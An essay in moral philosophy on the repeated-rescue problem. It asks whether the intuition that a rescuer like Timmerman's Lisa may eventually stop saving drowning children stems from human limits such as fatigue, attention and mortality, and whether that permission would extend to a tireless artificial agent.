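# Is the Intuition Against Endless Rescue a Product of Human Limits?

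## The repeated-rescue case and the argument from human limits

Repeated rescue is a problem in moral philosophy about how much a person must give up for strangers when each act of help takes little but the need never ends. Most people accept that a passer-by must pull a drowning child out of shallow water, even if it ruins their clothes. Most also seem to think that someone who met drowning children every day for life could at some point decline to save the next one. Philosophers disagree about whether that refusal is permissible. One suspicion is that people accept it only because they tire, lose sympathy, can attend to little at once, and die. If so, their judgement may be poor evidence of what morality requires, and may not apply to a rescuer without those limits, such as an artificial one.

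### One pond

The debate goes back to 1971, when refugees in East Bengal were dying from lack of food, shelter and medical care. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries ought to give away far more than they do. His argument rests on the principle that if a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, that person ought to do it. Singer applies this to someone who walks past a shallow pond, sees a child drowning, and can wade in and save the child with no harm beyond muddy clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that the walker must wade in.

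Singer then holds that neither distance nor the presence of other possible helpers weakens the duty, so the same principle covers donations to famine relief. In the 2009 book *The Life You Can Save*, Singer argues that someone who has just saved a child's life by donating $200 should not celebrate with champagne or a trip to the cinema, because the money spent on these, with a few other savings, could save another child. On this view, the donor must keep giving until a further gift would mean sacrificing something nearly as important as a child's life, such as an adequate education for the donor's own children.

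### Lisa and the ponds that refill

In Singer's example, a walker comes across a drowning child once. Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, argues that readers unknowingly assume the walker has never had to rescue a child before and will not have to again. Giving to charity is different, since anyone with spare income can always save one more person. Timmerman therefore proposes a case in which children keep drowning.

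A woman called Lisa hears from her bank that hackers have got into her account and will keep taking $200 every five minutes until she comes to the bank in person. The bank will not reimburse her, and it will seize her assets to cover any overdraft. It is less than five minutes from her work, but on the way she comes across hundreds of newly formed shallow ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Pulling one child out takes about five minutes, so each rescue costs her about $200. No one else is there to help, and every child she saves would otherwise have died. Once she enters the bank, all the children still in the water drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Timmerman adds that Lisa has no family or dependents, to exclude duties to relatives.

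Lisa can save twelve children in an hour at a cost of $2,400. If she saved just one child a day for the 80 years of life that Timmerman gives her, she would save about 29,200 children and lose about $5.8 million. Singer's principle would require far more than one rescue a day. Lisa would have to keep saving children until she had little more than enough for the rent on a studio apartment and a healthy diet. She would have to give up her house, car, books and art, and she could never replace them, because she would owe whatever she earned next to the next children.

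Timmerman claims that morality permits Lisa, on at least one day in those 80 years, to reach the bank early enough to enjoy something much less important than a child's life, such as a visit to the theatre. One such day is enough to refute the principle. Timmerman suspects that ordinary morality allows her a fair number of them, but also thinks that she must rescue a great many children. Timmerman's argument rests on Lisa's total sacrifice, and tiredness plays no part in the case.

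The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar reaction to a case where money hardly matters. In *More Drowning Children*, someone inherits a cabin downstream of an enormous city, and a drowning child floats past roughly every hour. Alexander thinks most people would treat a refusal to save the 37th child as a minor or excusable fault. But he thinks they would find it inexcusable if the same person later moved back to their home town and let a single child drown there, even if that rescue cost ten times as much as any at the cabin. If Alexander is right about these common-sense judgments, people are responding to more than the cost of the next rescue.

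Both authors report what they expect readers to think, without having surveyed anyone. Logins (2016) calls the common-sense intuitions behind Lisa's case "putative" in *Save the children!*, a reply to Timmerman.

### Why the judgements seem to conflict

So readers are supposed to hold that the walker must save the one child, but that Lisa may at some point decline the next easy rescue. The intuition at issue is that Lisa has this permission to stop. It is hard to reconcile with the verdict on the single pond, because the child in Lisa's hundredth pond will die without her help just as surely as the child in her first, and the rescue takes the same five minutes and $200. If the small sacrifice and the life at stake explain why she must save the first child, they seem to explain equally well why she must save the hundredth.

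Giving Lisa's interests a fixed extra weight over a stranger's does not limit how many rescues she must perform, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains. Suppose Lisa need only help when the benefit to the child is at least ten times her own loss. If one rescue involves a loss *c* and a benefit *b*, then *n* such rescues involve a loss *nc* and a benefit *nb*, and the ratio of benefit to loss is still *b*/*c*. So if every rescue passes the test, the whole series does too, however long it is. A permission to stop needs some other source, such as a rule that takes account of how much Lisa has already given up.

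The two judgements contradict each other only if we assume that whether Lisa must perform the next rescue depends solely on what she would sacrifice and how much good it would do, regardless of what came before or will come after. Those called moderates in this debate accept a limit on the sacrifice that duties of aid can require, and they reject this assumption. Extremists deny that there is such a limit, and many of them rely on the assumption to argue from a duty to perform a single pond rescue to a duty to lead a life of giving.

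### Costs and limits

A duty of aid is a moral requirement to help someone in need, and it is wrong not to fulfill it. A supererogatory act is good to do but goes beyond duty, so a person can decline it without doing wrong. The dispute about Lisa is over whether her rescues ever stop being duties and become supererogatory.

The aggregate cost is what all the rescues together cost the rescuer, not just the next one. For Lisa, the next rescue costs $200 and the aggregate is nearly everything she owns. Tanyi, in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, gives the example of a pound spent on chocolate that could instead help to save a child from a crippling illness. Going without one bar is trivial, but anyone who reasons this way about every spare pound ends up very poor.

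Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of one's time or resources. It can rise over the series of rescues even if each one costs $200. Lisa's first $200 might come out of savings she would hardly miss, while spending a later $200 might mean giving up her only chance to see a play.

Singer treats fatigue as a practical matter because people exhausted by overwork help less effectively. That reasoning allows Lisa a break only if the break lets her save more children overall. Yet the permission to stop also covers an evening at the theatre for its own sake.

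People who help those who are suffering over long periods often report exhaustion and blunted concern, known as compassion fatigue. A rescuer could have compassion fatigue and still be strong enough to lift a child.

Attention is scarce in the sense that a person can think about and care for only a few things at a time. While Lisa is searching the ponds, she can't read a novel or follow a friend's troubles.

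Mortality matters here because it limits a person's time. Lisa has about 80 years, and each evening she spends at the ponds leaves her one fewer for anything else.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument from human limits runs as follows.

1. People judge that Lisa may at some point decline the next cheap rescue.
2. Human limits explain why people judge this.
3. So the judgement is weak evidence that morality sets a limit to what Lisa must do.
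4. So the permission to stop may not extend to an agent without those limits.

The first two steps are claims about human psychology that experiments can test. Step 2 is open to doubt, because Alexander attributes the intuition to fading rewards. The first rescue brings pride and admiration, which have run out by the 37th. As evidence, Alexander notes that it seems harsh to demand 37 rescues a day even from someone who could do them in a few hours and still get everything else done. If Alexander is right, exhaustion is not the main source of the intuition, although fading satisfaction is arguably close to compassion fatigue.

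According to *Care and demandingness*, objecting that a moral claim is too demanding means treating its demanding implications as evidence against it. Step 3 is meant to remove that evidence. This requires a debunking explanation, which explains why people hold a judgement without relying on the judgement's being true. Finding a cause is not enough, since every judgement has causes. For example, a driver stuck in traffic may believe that the other lane is faster because being overtaken is annoying and therefore memorable. The driver would believe this whichever lane was faster, so the belief is very weak evidence about the lanes' speeds.

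Singer makes a move of this kind about the ordinary line between duty and charity. A society needs its members to obey rules against killing and stealing, and it can get by without their helping foreigners. This may explain where people draw the line, Singer allows, but it does not justify drawing it there. (Timmerman's answer to general doubts about intuitions is that they would equally undermine the verdict on the single pond.)

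Other causes of a judgement are also good reasons for it. People think that a nurse who has worked three shifts in a row should not start a fourth because they know what tiredness does, and tiredness is a good reason to send the nurse home. This is a justifying explanation, because the cause of the judgement also supports it wherever that cause is present. The reason would not apply to a nurse who never got tired.

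Step 4 moves from humans to other agents. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) raises the general question of how a moral theory changes if an artificial agent replaces the human one in it. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) speculates that because artificial agents have more memory and processing capacity than humans, they may have a greater moral obligation to be in certain states of belief. This implies nothing directly about rescue, but the reasoning is similar in that a human limit lightens an obligation and an agent without the limit bears more of it. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, gives a reason for caution. An artificial agent might reason well about morality yet have no conscious experience, and Semler thinks it unclear whether such an agent should have the same responsibilities as a human. Semler also holds that it would have no moral claims of its own, in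 which case it is hard to say whether giving something up would be a sacrifice for it.

### Discredited for everyone, or true only of humans

Step 4 can follow from the earlier steps in two different ways, which people often confuse. If human limits supply a debunking explanation, the intuition is bad evidence even about Lisa, and neither humans nor machines can rely on it. If they supply a justifying explanation, the intuition is correct about humans but does not apply to agents without those limits. Step 3 is then false as stated, because the intuition is good evidence about Lisa, though not about anyone very unlike her.

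Suppose Lisa has pulled children out of ponds every day for thirty years, and tonight she wants to keep $200 for the theatre. Someone who accepts the debunking explanation has to tell her that feeling she has done enough gives her little reason to think she has. Unless some other argument supports a limit, she should save the next child and rest only as much as she needs to keep rescuing. Someone who accepts the justifying explanation can tell her to go to the play, because her exhaustion, her numbness and the fact that she has perhaps fifty years left are real reasons to go.

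If Lisa were replaced by a rescuer who never tires or grows numb, can attend to many things at once, and does not die, the debunker would still say that the rescuer should save the next child. The defender of the justifying explanation would now agree, because the reasons that excused Lisa would be gone. Since people with opposite views of Lisa can agree about this rescuer, it doesn't follow that a human who stops is merely weak, even if a machine would have no excuse for stopping.

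The agreement is not guaranteed, though. Discrediting one piece of evidence for a limit does not show that there is no limit. The tireless rescuer might also have something to lose. Lisa loses money and what she could have bought with it, and a shortage of money is not among the four human limits. Even if she had endless stamina and an endless life, the hackers would still take $200 for every child she saves. If her total sacrifice entitles her to stop, as Timmerman holds, a tireless rescuer with a life and projects of its own may be entitled to stop as well.

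That leaves three positions. The first is that the intuition is an artefact of human limits and gives neither Lisa nor the tireless rescuer permission to stop. The second is that human limits justify the permission, so Lisa has it and the tireless rescuer does not. The third is that a tireless rescuer may also stop. Its defenders can appeal to a prerogative, which is a moral permission to give one's own life and projects more weight than an impartial view would. They can hold that any agent with a life and projects has this prerogative.

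## The view that the intuition is an artefact

Someone who thinks Lisa is never permitted to stop has to explain both why she must keep going and why so many people believe she may stop. Discrediting that belief would not show that her duty has no limit, so the best case for this view starts with an argument about what Lisa owes and then turns to psychology.

### From one easy rescue to all of them

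*Give Till It Hurts?* starts from a dilemma that the philosopher James Fishkin posed for moderates. If a principle requires people to save one life at a minor sacrifice, it also requires them to save the next, and with millions in need, rescuing others would soon take up most of their lives. But a principle weak enough to avoid this seems to let the walker leave the child in the pond.

Sin (2010), in *Trivial sacrifices, great demands*, accepts that the duty takes over people's lives. Sin's first premise is that affluent people act wrongly if they could easily save the starving and don't. The second is that positive duties (duties to help, as opposed to duties not to harm) are inexhaustible, so stopping is wrong even for someone who has already made many easy rescues. It follows that people must go on making trivial sacrifices until they have none left to make. Sin calls this demand "super-extreme"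 and expects common sense to resist it, but argues that we have to accept it because the premises are harder to refute.

The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. Lisa must make the first rescue, and each rescue she must make is followed by another just like it. As long as the next sacrifice is still trivial, she never reaches a rescue that she may decline.

That proviso gives the duty an end point. Suppose Lisa has $50,000 beyond what she needs for food and rent, and could give up any $200 of it without much loss. After 250 rescues at $200 each, the next would come out of her rent, and the loss would no longer be trivial. Sin's two premises leave open whether she must continue from there. But they imply that she may not stop after a hundred rescues, with $30,000 left, just because she has already made so many.

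A moderate can instead reject the conclusion of the same argument and infer that one of its two premises is false. The claim that the duty is inexhaustible looks like the more doubtful one. Whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise depends on how much we should trust our resistance to the conclusion, which is why extremists are interested in where that resistance comes from.

### Whether past rescues count

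Many moderates say that what Lisa owes the next child depends partly on what she has already done or will do later. Semrau and Forcehimes (2017), in *Beneficence*, call this the idea that agglomeration matters. They argue that several recent proposals that rely on it to limit duties of aid all fail.

One of their complaints is that some of these limits are arbitrary. If Lisa may stop after 500 rescues, something should explain why the number isn't 499 or 501. They exempt Liam Murphy's view that people need only do what they would have to do if everyone did their fair share. That view gives a principled cut-off, but it seems to offer Lisa no relief, since no one else is there to take a share. The complaint is hardly decisive, though, because a limit can exist even if no one can say exactly where it falls, just as tea becomes cool enough to drink at some point even though no one can name the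 second.

Moderates have a harder time explaining what Lisa's earlier rescues have to do with the child now in the water, who gained nothing from them. Extremists can let her history matter when a rest would help her save more children, but moderates want it to matter in other cases too.

Kagan (1982) adds a test that most defences of a limit fail. A defence must explain both why morality sometimes requires the best act and why a sacrifice it doesn't require is still permissible and even admirable. If a moderate says that the hundredth child has no claim on Lisa, that would explain why she may walk past, but not why we would admire her for wading in.

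*Living High and Letting Die* (Unger 1996), a book-length defence of Singer's conclusion, uses a story to test whether past giving excuses a refusal. Unger imagines a donor of modest means who has given a quarter of the year's income to aid groups. In late December another appeal arrives from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. The donor thinks "enough is enough" and throws it away. Later that day, the donor comes across a birdwatcher with a badly wounded leg, has the same thought and drives on, and the birdwatcher loses the leg. Unger reports that people judge the donor leniently for throwing away the appeal but severely for leaving the birdwatcher. The donor's record of giving is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference in judgement.

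The donor might reply that the record covers only appeals by post, a common kind of situation, whereas meeting a wounded stranger is a new kind. Unger answers that every situation belongs to countless kinds, and that the relevant kind here is a chance to spare someone a serious loss without doing anything wrong, which both scenes offer.

The story shows that giving away a quarter of one's income doesn't excuse leaving one visible stranger to lose a leg, but it leaves open whether a larger amount of past help would. Testing that would require the driver to meet a wounded birdwatcher every few minutes for life, which is close to Timmerman's case about Lisa.

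### Why people resist

Besides the explanation based on what a society needs, Singer offers an evolutionary one in *The Life You Can Save*. For most of human history people lived in small groups and could help only those near them, which may be why distant strangers move us so little. Singer denies that this history justifies our indifference. But the explanation covers only indifference to people far away, so it doesn't apply to Lisa's case, where the children are right in front of her.

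Unger looks for the explanation in habits of thought. The book's main puzzle compares two acts. In one, the driver of a vintage sedan refuses to take the wounded birdwatcher to hospital, which would have cost the driver over $5,000. In the other, someone ignores a request from UNICEF for $100, which is enough to save more than thirty children on Unger's working figure of $3 a life. Most people condemn the driver and excuse the other person, although the children had more to lose and helping them cost much less. (As a sign of how common the lenient attitude is, Unger notes that the US Committee for UNICEF wrote to over 450,000 promising donors almost every month in 1993, and that slightly under 1 per cent gave anything each time. Of course, people may also bin such letters while thinking they shouldn't.)

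Unger considers nine differences between the two cases, including distance, emergency and whether anyone else could help, and argues that none matters morally. On his account, our reactions depend on how conspicuous the need is. Yet we don't believe that conspicuousness matters in itself. If we could save either 99 strangers whose need is obvious to us or 100 whose need is not, we think we should save the 100.

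Unger argues that we fall into "futility thinking" when need is inconspicuous. If we knew only that others were in great need, we would rightly see a strong reason to help. But we also know that many will suffer whatever we do, and we come to think of the needy mainly as members of a hopelessly large group. Saving a few of them then feels like taking a drop out of an ocean, and we wrongly conclude that there is no strong reason to save any. Conspicuous need can break this pattern because it makes us think of those in front of us as people who need help.

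This seems at first to get Lisa's case wrong. The drowning children are in plain view, so we would expect people to tell her to keep going, but Timmerman expects them not to. However, Unger also describes an anthropologist who knows an African village well and sees an earthquake strike it, then hears on the radio that thousands of other villages are suffering too. The anthropologist takes a billionaire's jet to bring the village medicine. Most people disapprove, and Unger thinks this is because news of the other villages has made this one's need less salient. Hundreds of ponds with new drowning children every day might make each child's need less salient in the same way.

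Unger also describes the thought of a "continuing mess". Driving the birdwatcher to hospital seems to solve a problem completely, while children are still dying after a donation. Unger calls this contrast an illusion, because the wounded leg was also part of the world's mess. The idea of a continuing mess fits Lisa's case better than distance does, since the ponds look the same after her hundredth rescue as before her first. It would also fit Alexander's case, where the river by the cabin keeps bringing children, while the home town has a single child and one rescue can solve the problem.

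Unger's last chapter complicates this view by proposing that the standards for moral words change with the context. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, points out, and Unger accepts, that this makes it "perfectly correct" to say in normal conversation that we have no obligations to the distant children. Feldman argues that this consequence undermines the earlier chapters and that the ways of avoiding the conflict all fail. If Feldman is right, someone who says over dinner that Lisa may stop could be telling the truth, and there would be no error to explain.

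*The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1989) discusses the argument that morality must make room for people's biased point of view. Kagan answers in part that the bias depends on how we hold our beliefs. A belief is pale when we accept it but it makes little impression on us, and vivid when we fully take in what it means. A smoker may believe palely that smoking kills, then vividly after a friend's funeral. According to Moral Apologetics' *Summary of Chapter 4 of John Hare’s The Moral Gap*, Kagan claims that if all our beliefs were vivid, especially those about other people's interests, we would tend to act as an impartial morality requires.

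The philosopher John Hare thinks Kagan exaggerates human powers here. A further problem is that Kagan's claim concerns what would motivate us. Lisa could believe vividly in the hundredth child's terror, and also in everything she has lost, and still think she was entitled to stop. To debunk the intuition, the claim would have to cover what we would judge as well as what we would do.

Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, cites neuroscience research to argue more generally that moral intuitions are fundamentally emotional responses and should play only a modest role in moral reasoning. Timmerman's answer to general doubts about intuitions also applies here, since our horror at a single drowning child is emotional too.

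### Braddock's argument from unreliability

*Defusing the Demandingness Objection* (Braddock 2013) is the most systematic attempt to discredit the intuition. It targets the argument that a certain moral view demands too much of us and is therefore mistaken, since any view that demands too much is mistaken. Applied to Lisa, the objection would be that Sin's position demands too much of her and must therefore be wrong.

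Braddock asks what justifies the premise that a view demands too much. In the examples Braddock finds most plausible, the support comes from intuition. An intuition is reliable in the relevant sense if whatever produces it tends to produce true beliefs. Braddock argues that the known causes of our intuitions about demandingness are not reliable, and that their other plausible causes would not make them reliable either. Braddock infers that we aren't justified in holding these intuitions.

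The step about other causes is essential. Suppose a witness has taken a bribe from the defendant. The bribe is a bad reason to believe the testimony, but the witness may also have seen the whole event. Before we dismiss the testimony, we need some reason to think that the witness didn't see it. In the same way, it isn't enough for Braddock to find one disreputable influence on the intuition if a better one may also have shaped it.

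Self-interest is an obvious candidate for an unreliable cause of the intuition. Comfortable people would dislike a morality that took most of their money whether or not it was correct, so their dislike is poor evidence against it. Custom is another candidate. If people count as reasonable whatever their neighbours give, giving a tenth of income will seem excessive in one place and stingy in another. Both judgements can't be right unless morality varies with what the neighbours give. Futility thinking would also be unreliable, because it makes the case for saving a child seem weaker when other children are dying too, although the child has just as much to lose.

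It is much harder to show that the intuition has no reliable cause. When people judge that Lisa may stop, they may be thinking about what it is like to give up a house, books and evenings with friends, knowing that nothing will ever replace them. A moderate will say that they are accurately perceiving a serious loss. Braddock can reply that people can perceive a loss accurately without knowing when it outweighs a child's life. I think it takes further argument to show that we are also bad at the weighing.

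If the argument succeeds, it removes an objection to views like Sin's, but those views still need support of their own. The argument casts doubt only on intuitions about demandingness, whereas Singer rejects the whole practice of testing moral theories against intuitions. In the passage that opens *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Singer welcomes Unger's book as the most serious challenge to that practice so far.

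The more general attack is risky for extremists. Davis (2024), in *The Moral Status of Beneficence*, also denies that intuitions about aid have much value as evidence, but thinks that setting them aside favours either a demanding answer or a minimalist one, on which people have no obligation to contribute to aid unless they have voluntarily taken one on. An extremist who starts from the single pond case therefore has to discredit the intuition that we may stop rescuing people while keeping the intuition that the first rescue is required.

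### Self-interest and custom are not human limits

These explanations differ in whether they involve human limits. Singer's point about what societies need concerns custom, and a community of people who never tired or died could have the same custom if it also got by without helping outsiders. Singer's evolutionary explanation concerns human nature, but specifically its origin in small groups, not exhaustion or a short life.

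*If Oxfam ran the world*, Martha Nussbaum's review in the London Review of Books, takes Unger to be accusing people of "self-serving irrationality". Self-interest may well explain why they excuse themselves for ignoring UNICEF's letters, but it explains their responses to some of Unger's other cases less well. People approve of an employee who takes a billionaire's yacht to save one woman from the sea, costing the billionaire over a million dollars, but disapprove of an accountant who moves a million dollars from a billionaire's account to UNICEF and so helps to save ten thousand lives. The billionaire bears the cost in both cases, so futility thinking explains the difference better than self-interest does. Futility thinking is close to a limit of attention, since someone who could keep ten thousand people in mind as individuals might never lump them together.

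Kagan's explanation in terms of pale beliefs also belongs with those that appeal to limited attention, because no one can vividly imagine every drowning child at once. Tedesco's explanation in terms of emotion has no special connection with human limits, and Sin's argument needs no psychological explanation.

The distinction affects who should distrust the intuition. If it comes from self-interest, a judge with nothing to lose should not share it, however tired. If it comes from custom, it should vary between societies whose members tire and die in the same way. There is reason to expect a tireless judge to lose it only if it comes from human limits.

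### Whether morality can ask too much

Extremists can also question why a heavy demand should count against a moral view at all. In *Care and demandingness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares moral claims with claims about facts and about one's own good. A driver who took a wrong turn hours ago can't conclude that the turn was right because going back would be difficult. Someone's legs don't matter less to them because the treatment needed to save them is expensive. Nothing guarantees that facts or prudence won't demand too much of us, and Carlsmith doubts that morality offers such a guarantee either, at least to the extent that it grows out of caring about things. If Lisa cares about the children, the number of ponds doesn't change what each child is worth.

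One reply, part of which Carlsmith accepts, is that obligations differ from facts. A fact holds whether or not anyone can bear it, but people have to live by an obligation, and others will blame them if they don't. If moral obligations are rules that people adopt in order to live together, they may resemble taxes, which no community can set so high that hardly anyone pays. What others may demand of Lisa would then be a separate question from the worth of each child.

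Arneson (2004) gives extremists a way to answer much of this reply. An act can be wrong because it fails to bring about the best result, while the person who does it deserves no blame because doing better would have been exceptionally hard. On that view, Lisa acts wrongly when she goes to the theatre after thirty years at the ponds, but no one should blame her for it. People who say she "may" stop might be confusing an excuse with a permission. Moderates will respond that Lisa wants to know what she has to do tonight, and that telling her she would be blameless doesn't answer that question.

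The comparison with taxes also makes the limit depend on what people can and will do. A community whose members never tired might keep following a much more demanding rule. So even if the reply works for Lisa, it may not work for a very different rescuer.

### The finitude version, reconstructed

The following argument is a reconstruction. It takes materials from Sin, Unger, Kagan and Braddock and applies them to all four human limits.

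People judge Lisa's case by imagining themselves in her place. The case specifies that each rescue takes five minutes and $200, but people imagine more than that. They picture their arms aching and sense that the hundredth face would move them less than the first. They can't keep hundreds of children in mind, so they think of a crowd that no one could ever finish saving. They also feel that they are losing one of the limited number of evenings in their lives. By the hundredth pond, the next rescue seems to demand more and achieve less than it does.

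Feelings such as tiredness and numbness would arise whether or not morality set a limit. Tired people want to stop even when they mustn't, as when a newborn needs feeding at night. A child doesn't matter less because ninety-nine others needed help first, or because the rescuer has become numb to seeing children drown. If such feelings produce the judgement that Lisa may stop, that judgement is weak evidence that she may.

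This version avoids the danger that Davis points out. When people judge the single pond, they imagine a fresh rescuer and one child they can picture clearly. Fatigue, numbness and crowding have hardly any effect yet, so an argument that attributes the intuition that the rescuer may stop to these factors can leave the duty to wade in intact. The debunker can then use that duty as the first premise of Sin's argument. The combination is stronger than either part alone because Sin gives a reason to think Lisa must go on, and the finitude version weakens the main reason to think she needn't.

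Mortality is the most awkward of the four limits for the debunker, because Lisa's time really is short and she is not mistaken about what she loses when she gives up an evening. The debunker can reply that the children are mortal too, and that a child who drowns loses far more than an evening. Lisa's short life therefore gives her no obvious advantage over a child whose life would be far shorter, though her evening may still have value.

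Money is a further difficulty, because Timmerman bases Lisa's permission to stop on her total sacrifice, not on exhaustion. The debunker needs to explain why the total affects our judgement if it doesn't matter. One speculative answer is that creatures who tire and die need a rule of thumb for stopping before they ruin themselves. They might go on applying the rule when they are in no danger of collapse, much as people who grew up hungry may hoard food long after they have enough. A moderate can just as easily say that people object to Lisa's losing nearly everything she owns because that is a great deal to lose. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether people still think she may stop once they are convinced that she will never tire, grow numb or die.

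## The view that human limits justify the permission to stop

Harriet Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and then went back between 13 and 19 times, leading between 70 and 300 people to freedom. An old head injury gave her seizures and sudden attacks of sleep, and there were rewards for her capture. Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, imagines someone complaining that she gave her own comfort too much weight, since she could probably have made one more trip. Sobel finds this complaint outrageous and says that a standard by which even Tubman counts as selfish is "not suitable for human beings".

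Tubman's rescues were far more dangerous than Lisa's, so they can't show whether Lisa may decline a rescue that requires little sacrifice. But the phrase "for human beings" expresses the second of the three positions on Lisa's case, that her human limits are good reasons for letting her stop.

Defenders of this position have to explain how a fact about human beings can limit a duty. Inability can limit one, since someone who can't swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child. But Lisa can manage the next rescue, and probably the one after that, so the limit has to come from something short of inability.

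### The personal point of view

Samuel Scheffler offered the best-known explanation in his 1982 book *The Rejection of Consequentialism*. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, judged impartially. An impartial ranking gives Lisa's friendships and books the same weight as anyone else's, but how much they matter to her doesn't depend on where they come in that ranking. Scheffler calls this the natural independence of the personal point of view. He argues that a moral theory should reflect it because it is a deep fact about the people who must live by the theory.

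A consequentialist could take account of people's special concern for their own projects by counting frustrated projects as bad outcomes and requiring everyone to minimise the total. Scheffler allows that this is one reasonable response. Another is to grant a prerogative, which frees people from having to justify everything they do by the impartial ranking of outcomes.

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel describes a permission to multiply one's own interests by a certain number and then do whatever comes out best. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. Suppose Joe would lose 100 units of well-being by giving up a kidney, and Sally would lose 500 by dying. If both losses count equally, Joe should give her the kidney. If he may multiply his own loss by ten, it counts as 1,000 and he may keep the kidney. He may also ignore the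 multiplier and give the kidney away, which would still be the better act.

Kagan objected that the same arithmetic would also permit killing. If Joe could avoid losing a kidney only by killing Sally, his loss would again count as 1,000 against her 500, so he would be permitted to kill her. Almost no one thinks he may. Scheffler replied that consequentialists can find indirect reasons to treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, but Sobel thinks this doesn't answer the general criticism.

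Like any fixed extra weight, the multiplier also gives no reason to treat Lisa's hundredth rescue differently from her first. To get a permission to stop from Scheffler's prerogative, we have to add up her losses over the whole series, or suppose that each evening is a greater loss to her than the one before.

Scheffler's basic argument requires only an agent whose concerns carry more weight for that agent than they do in an impartial ranking. An agent that never tired or died could fit this description. Human limits do affect how often the prerogative is useful. If Lisa had endless money and could watch a play while she searched the ponds, saving children would rarely compete with her own projects. When her limits do create a conflict, she is entitled to settle it in her own favour because she has a point of view of her own.

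A mind with unlimited attention might still have a personal point of view. Someone could argue that people care most about a few friends and projects partly because they can't keep everyone in mind, so a mind without that limit would perhaps care about everyone equally, leaving no independent point of view for morality to reflect. But attention and concern are different, and a parent who could closely follow every child in the city might still love their own the most. A defender of the second position needs a reason for stopping that applies only to agents with human limits. The argument from the personal point of view therefore better supports the third position, on which a tireless rescuer may also stop, unless Scheffler's later work on how mortality shapes what people value changes the picture.

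### Difficulty as well as cost

Philosophers usually measure how demanding a duty is by how much worse off it leaves the person who complies. McElwee (2023), in *Cost and Psychological Difficulty*, argues that a duty can also be demanding because it is hard to bring oneself to do what it requires. McElwee holds that the relevance of this difficulty can't be reduced to loss of welfare. Difficulty is meant to explain why people are permitted to favour themselves over others, their loved ones over strangers, and their short-term good over their long-term good. Loss of welfare is a poor explanation of the last permission, because the harder choice would leave them better off.

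If McElwee is right, enough difficulty can cancel a requirement even when complying wouldn't take much sacrifice. In *Demandingness objections in ethics*, McElwee argued that complaints about demandingness apply mainly to what a theory says people must do, and much less to how it ranks their options. Saving the hundredth child can therefore still be the best thing Lisa could do tonight, even after it has stopped being her duty. That would explain why we would admire her for wading in, which is half of what Kagan asks a defence of limits to explain.

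In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell measures demands by difficulty alone, and compares two cases to support this. In the first, you could save many lives by donating a certain portion of your savings, but you have never seriously considered doing anything like it. In the second, you set up a payment of the same size while sleepwalking, and dreaming about it gets you used to the idea. When you wake up, you only have to leave the payment in place. You would lose the same amount in both cases, but Chappell thinks the first demand is greater because it takes more willpower to meet.

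The effort that counts here is effort of will. Chappell compares it to the effort of getting yourself to the gym, as opposed to the effort of lifting the weights. Lisa's aching arms would therefore count only to the extent that they made her suffer or made it harder for her to decide on another rescue.

Chappell turns this into a moral theory with a ceiling on the effort it requires. People must do as much good as they can without exceeding the ceiling. If they choose to put in more effort, they must still do as much good as that effort allows. The ceiling is the effort a person must be willing to make to count as adequately concerned about others. Chappell takes the standard of adequate concern from a theory of when people deserve blame.

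For repeated rescue, difficulty has an advantage over a fixed multiplier. The hundredth rescue requires the same sacrifice as the first, but starting it may take Lisa much more effort. Extremists ask what her earlier rescues have to do with the child now in the water. One answer is that those rescues have worn down her ability to make herself go on. This depends on how people respond to repetition. If rescuing became a habit, the hundredth rescue might be the easiest so far, and then practice would strengthen her duty.

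Chappell's ceiling also faces a counterexample. Chappell says it should never be permissible to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater (2023) argues in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that the theory breaks this rule. Suppose someone could save one child from a collapsing building by letting their arms be crushed, or two children by letting their arms be crushed and also catching a cold. Losing both arms is such a great sacrifice that the theory lets them do nothing. But because the cold makes saving both children slightly harder, the theory also lets them save just one.

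The obvious fix is to require people to look for better options that take roughly the same effort. Slater replies that they would then have to look again from each new level, until the small extra efforts added up to an enormous demand. Lisa faces this problem because she can always save another child with a little more effort. Chappell says only that the ceiling might "perhaps even" take past actions into account, but in Lisa's case it must, because otherwise it could rise at every pond.

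### Two rescuers at the same ponds

Suppose Mara and Tom each save one child a day from ponds like Lisa's. Over a year, each loses $73,000 and spends about 30 hours on rescues. Tom finds the rescues no harder than taking out the bins. Mara nearly drowned as a girl, finds every rescue agonising, and has to force herself to go near the water each morning. Both want to know whether they may take tomorrow off.

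If only money and time count, Mara and Tom have equally good claims to a day off. That seems wrong, but people who measure a duty's demands by how much a person loses can avoid this conclusion by saying that difficulty makes a duty more demanding only through the further losses it brings. Mara's dread is unpleasant, and it may spoil her breakfast and her sleep. She has lost more than Tom, which explains why her claim is stronger.

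To tell the two views apart, we need a case in which Mara has the same difficulty but no extra suffering. Suppose her dread is brief and ends as soon as she touches the water, and her relief afterwards is pleasant enough that her days go as well as Tom's overall. She still has to force herself into the water every morning. Chappell describes a lazy person in a similar position, who knows that exercise will feel good from the start and still struggles to begin. On the cost view, Mara's claim is now no better than Tom's. McElwee's and Chappell's views still give her a better claim, as long as her difficulty doesn't come from a lack of concern for the children.

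Many readers will probably still feel that morality is more demanding for Mara. This is some evidence for McElwee's view, though they may still be imagining her dread as something bad for her. In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) notes that moral burdens can be understood either as losses of welfare or as effort and difficulty, and stays neutral between the two.

The choice affects which human limits matter. Fatigue and compassion fatigue can make an act harder to choose, so they fit the difficulty view well. A short life and scarce attention mostly make Lisa's evening more valuable to her, so she gives up more by spending it on a rescue. They add to the difficulty only if knowing the evening's value makes it harder for her to give up.

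### Not being able to bring oneself to do it

Mara's difficulty comes from a childhood accident. If it came from contempt for children, few people would think she had earned a day off.

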